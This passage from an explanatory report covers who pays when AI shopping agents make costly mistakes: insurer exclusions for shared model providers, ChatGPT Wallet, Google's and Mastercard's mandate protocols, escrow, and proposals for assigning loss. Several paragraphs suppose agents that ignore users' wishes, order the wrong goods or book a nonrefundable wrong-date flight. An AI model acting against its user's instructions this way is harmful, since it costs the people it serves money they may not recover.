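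Shared models are a bigger problem because one fault could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues, who advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of these providers' models for now. This exclusion protects insurers but leaves operators without cover when many of their clients lose money together, which is also when an operator is most likely to go bankrupt.

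### Payments and law in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) reports that agents can use the wallet to pay merchants, but the user has to approve every purchase. OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchant and preserve the usual rights to dispute a card payment. Those rights may not settle a case in which the agent orders the wrong thing and the merchant delivers exactly what was ordered.

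Other systems let a user give permission in advance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records that permission in signed "mandates", which can cover a specific basket of goods or set general limits for later purchases. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is similar but shows the merchant and the payment network only the details each needs. Hua and colleagues point out that neither provides escrow, collateral or compensation. The x402 system only moves payments. At least one other protocol, from the company Virtuals, uses escrow.

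Mastercard also has technology for purchases by consumers' agents and for payments between machines. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* reports that Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, stresses knowing which agent is buying, who gave it permission and what it may buy. None of this would stop an agent from booking a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date within its budget. The bank may see what the agent spent but have no record of what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

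| Purpose | Available by late 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Proving what the user wanted | Approval of each purchase, or signed spending limits | Signed records of priorities and acceptable trade-offs |
| Holding the fee until the work passes | Escrow in at least one protocol | Escrow as a standard step |
| Giving the operator a stake | No common requirement | A bond or collateral for each job |
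| Making one agent's company answer for another's | General contract and liability law | Recursive liability and firebreaks |
| Compensating large losses | Mostly older policies not written for AI | Policies priced on tests of each agent |

US law can't hold an AI agent itself responsible (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026), so any remedy has to come from a person or a company. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls consumers' legal protections "murky". According to Wagman, when an agent stays within its budget but ignores the user's wishes, there is no rule yet on whether the loss should fall on the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform or the payment company. She doubts that the companies now writing the payment protocols will settle the question, because each would prefer another to bear the loss.

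Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears a loss, for example by asking which party could prevent the harm most cheaply. Her model is the card industry's rule, when chip cards were introduced, that whichever party had not adopted the chip bore certain losses from counterfeit cards. That rule was easy to apply because anyone could find out whether a shop had a chip reader. Judging whether an agent weighed a traveler's wishes properly is much harder. A rule for agents could instead specify a simple check, such as comparing the reservation with the calendar, and make any operator that can't show it ran the check pay for a wrong date.
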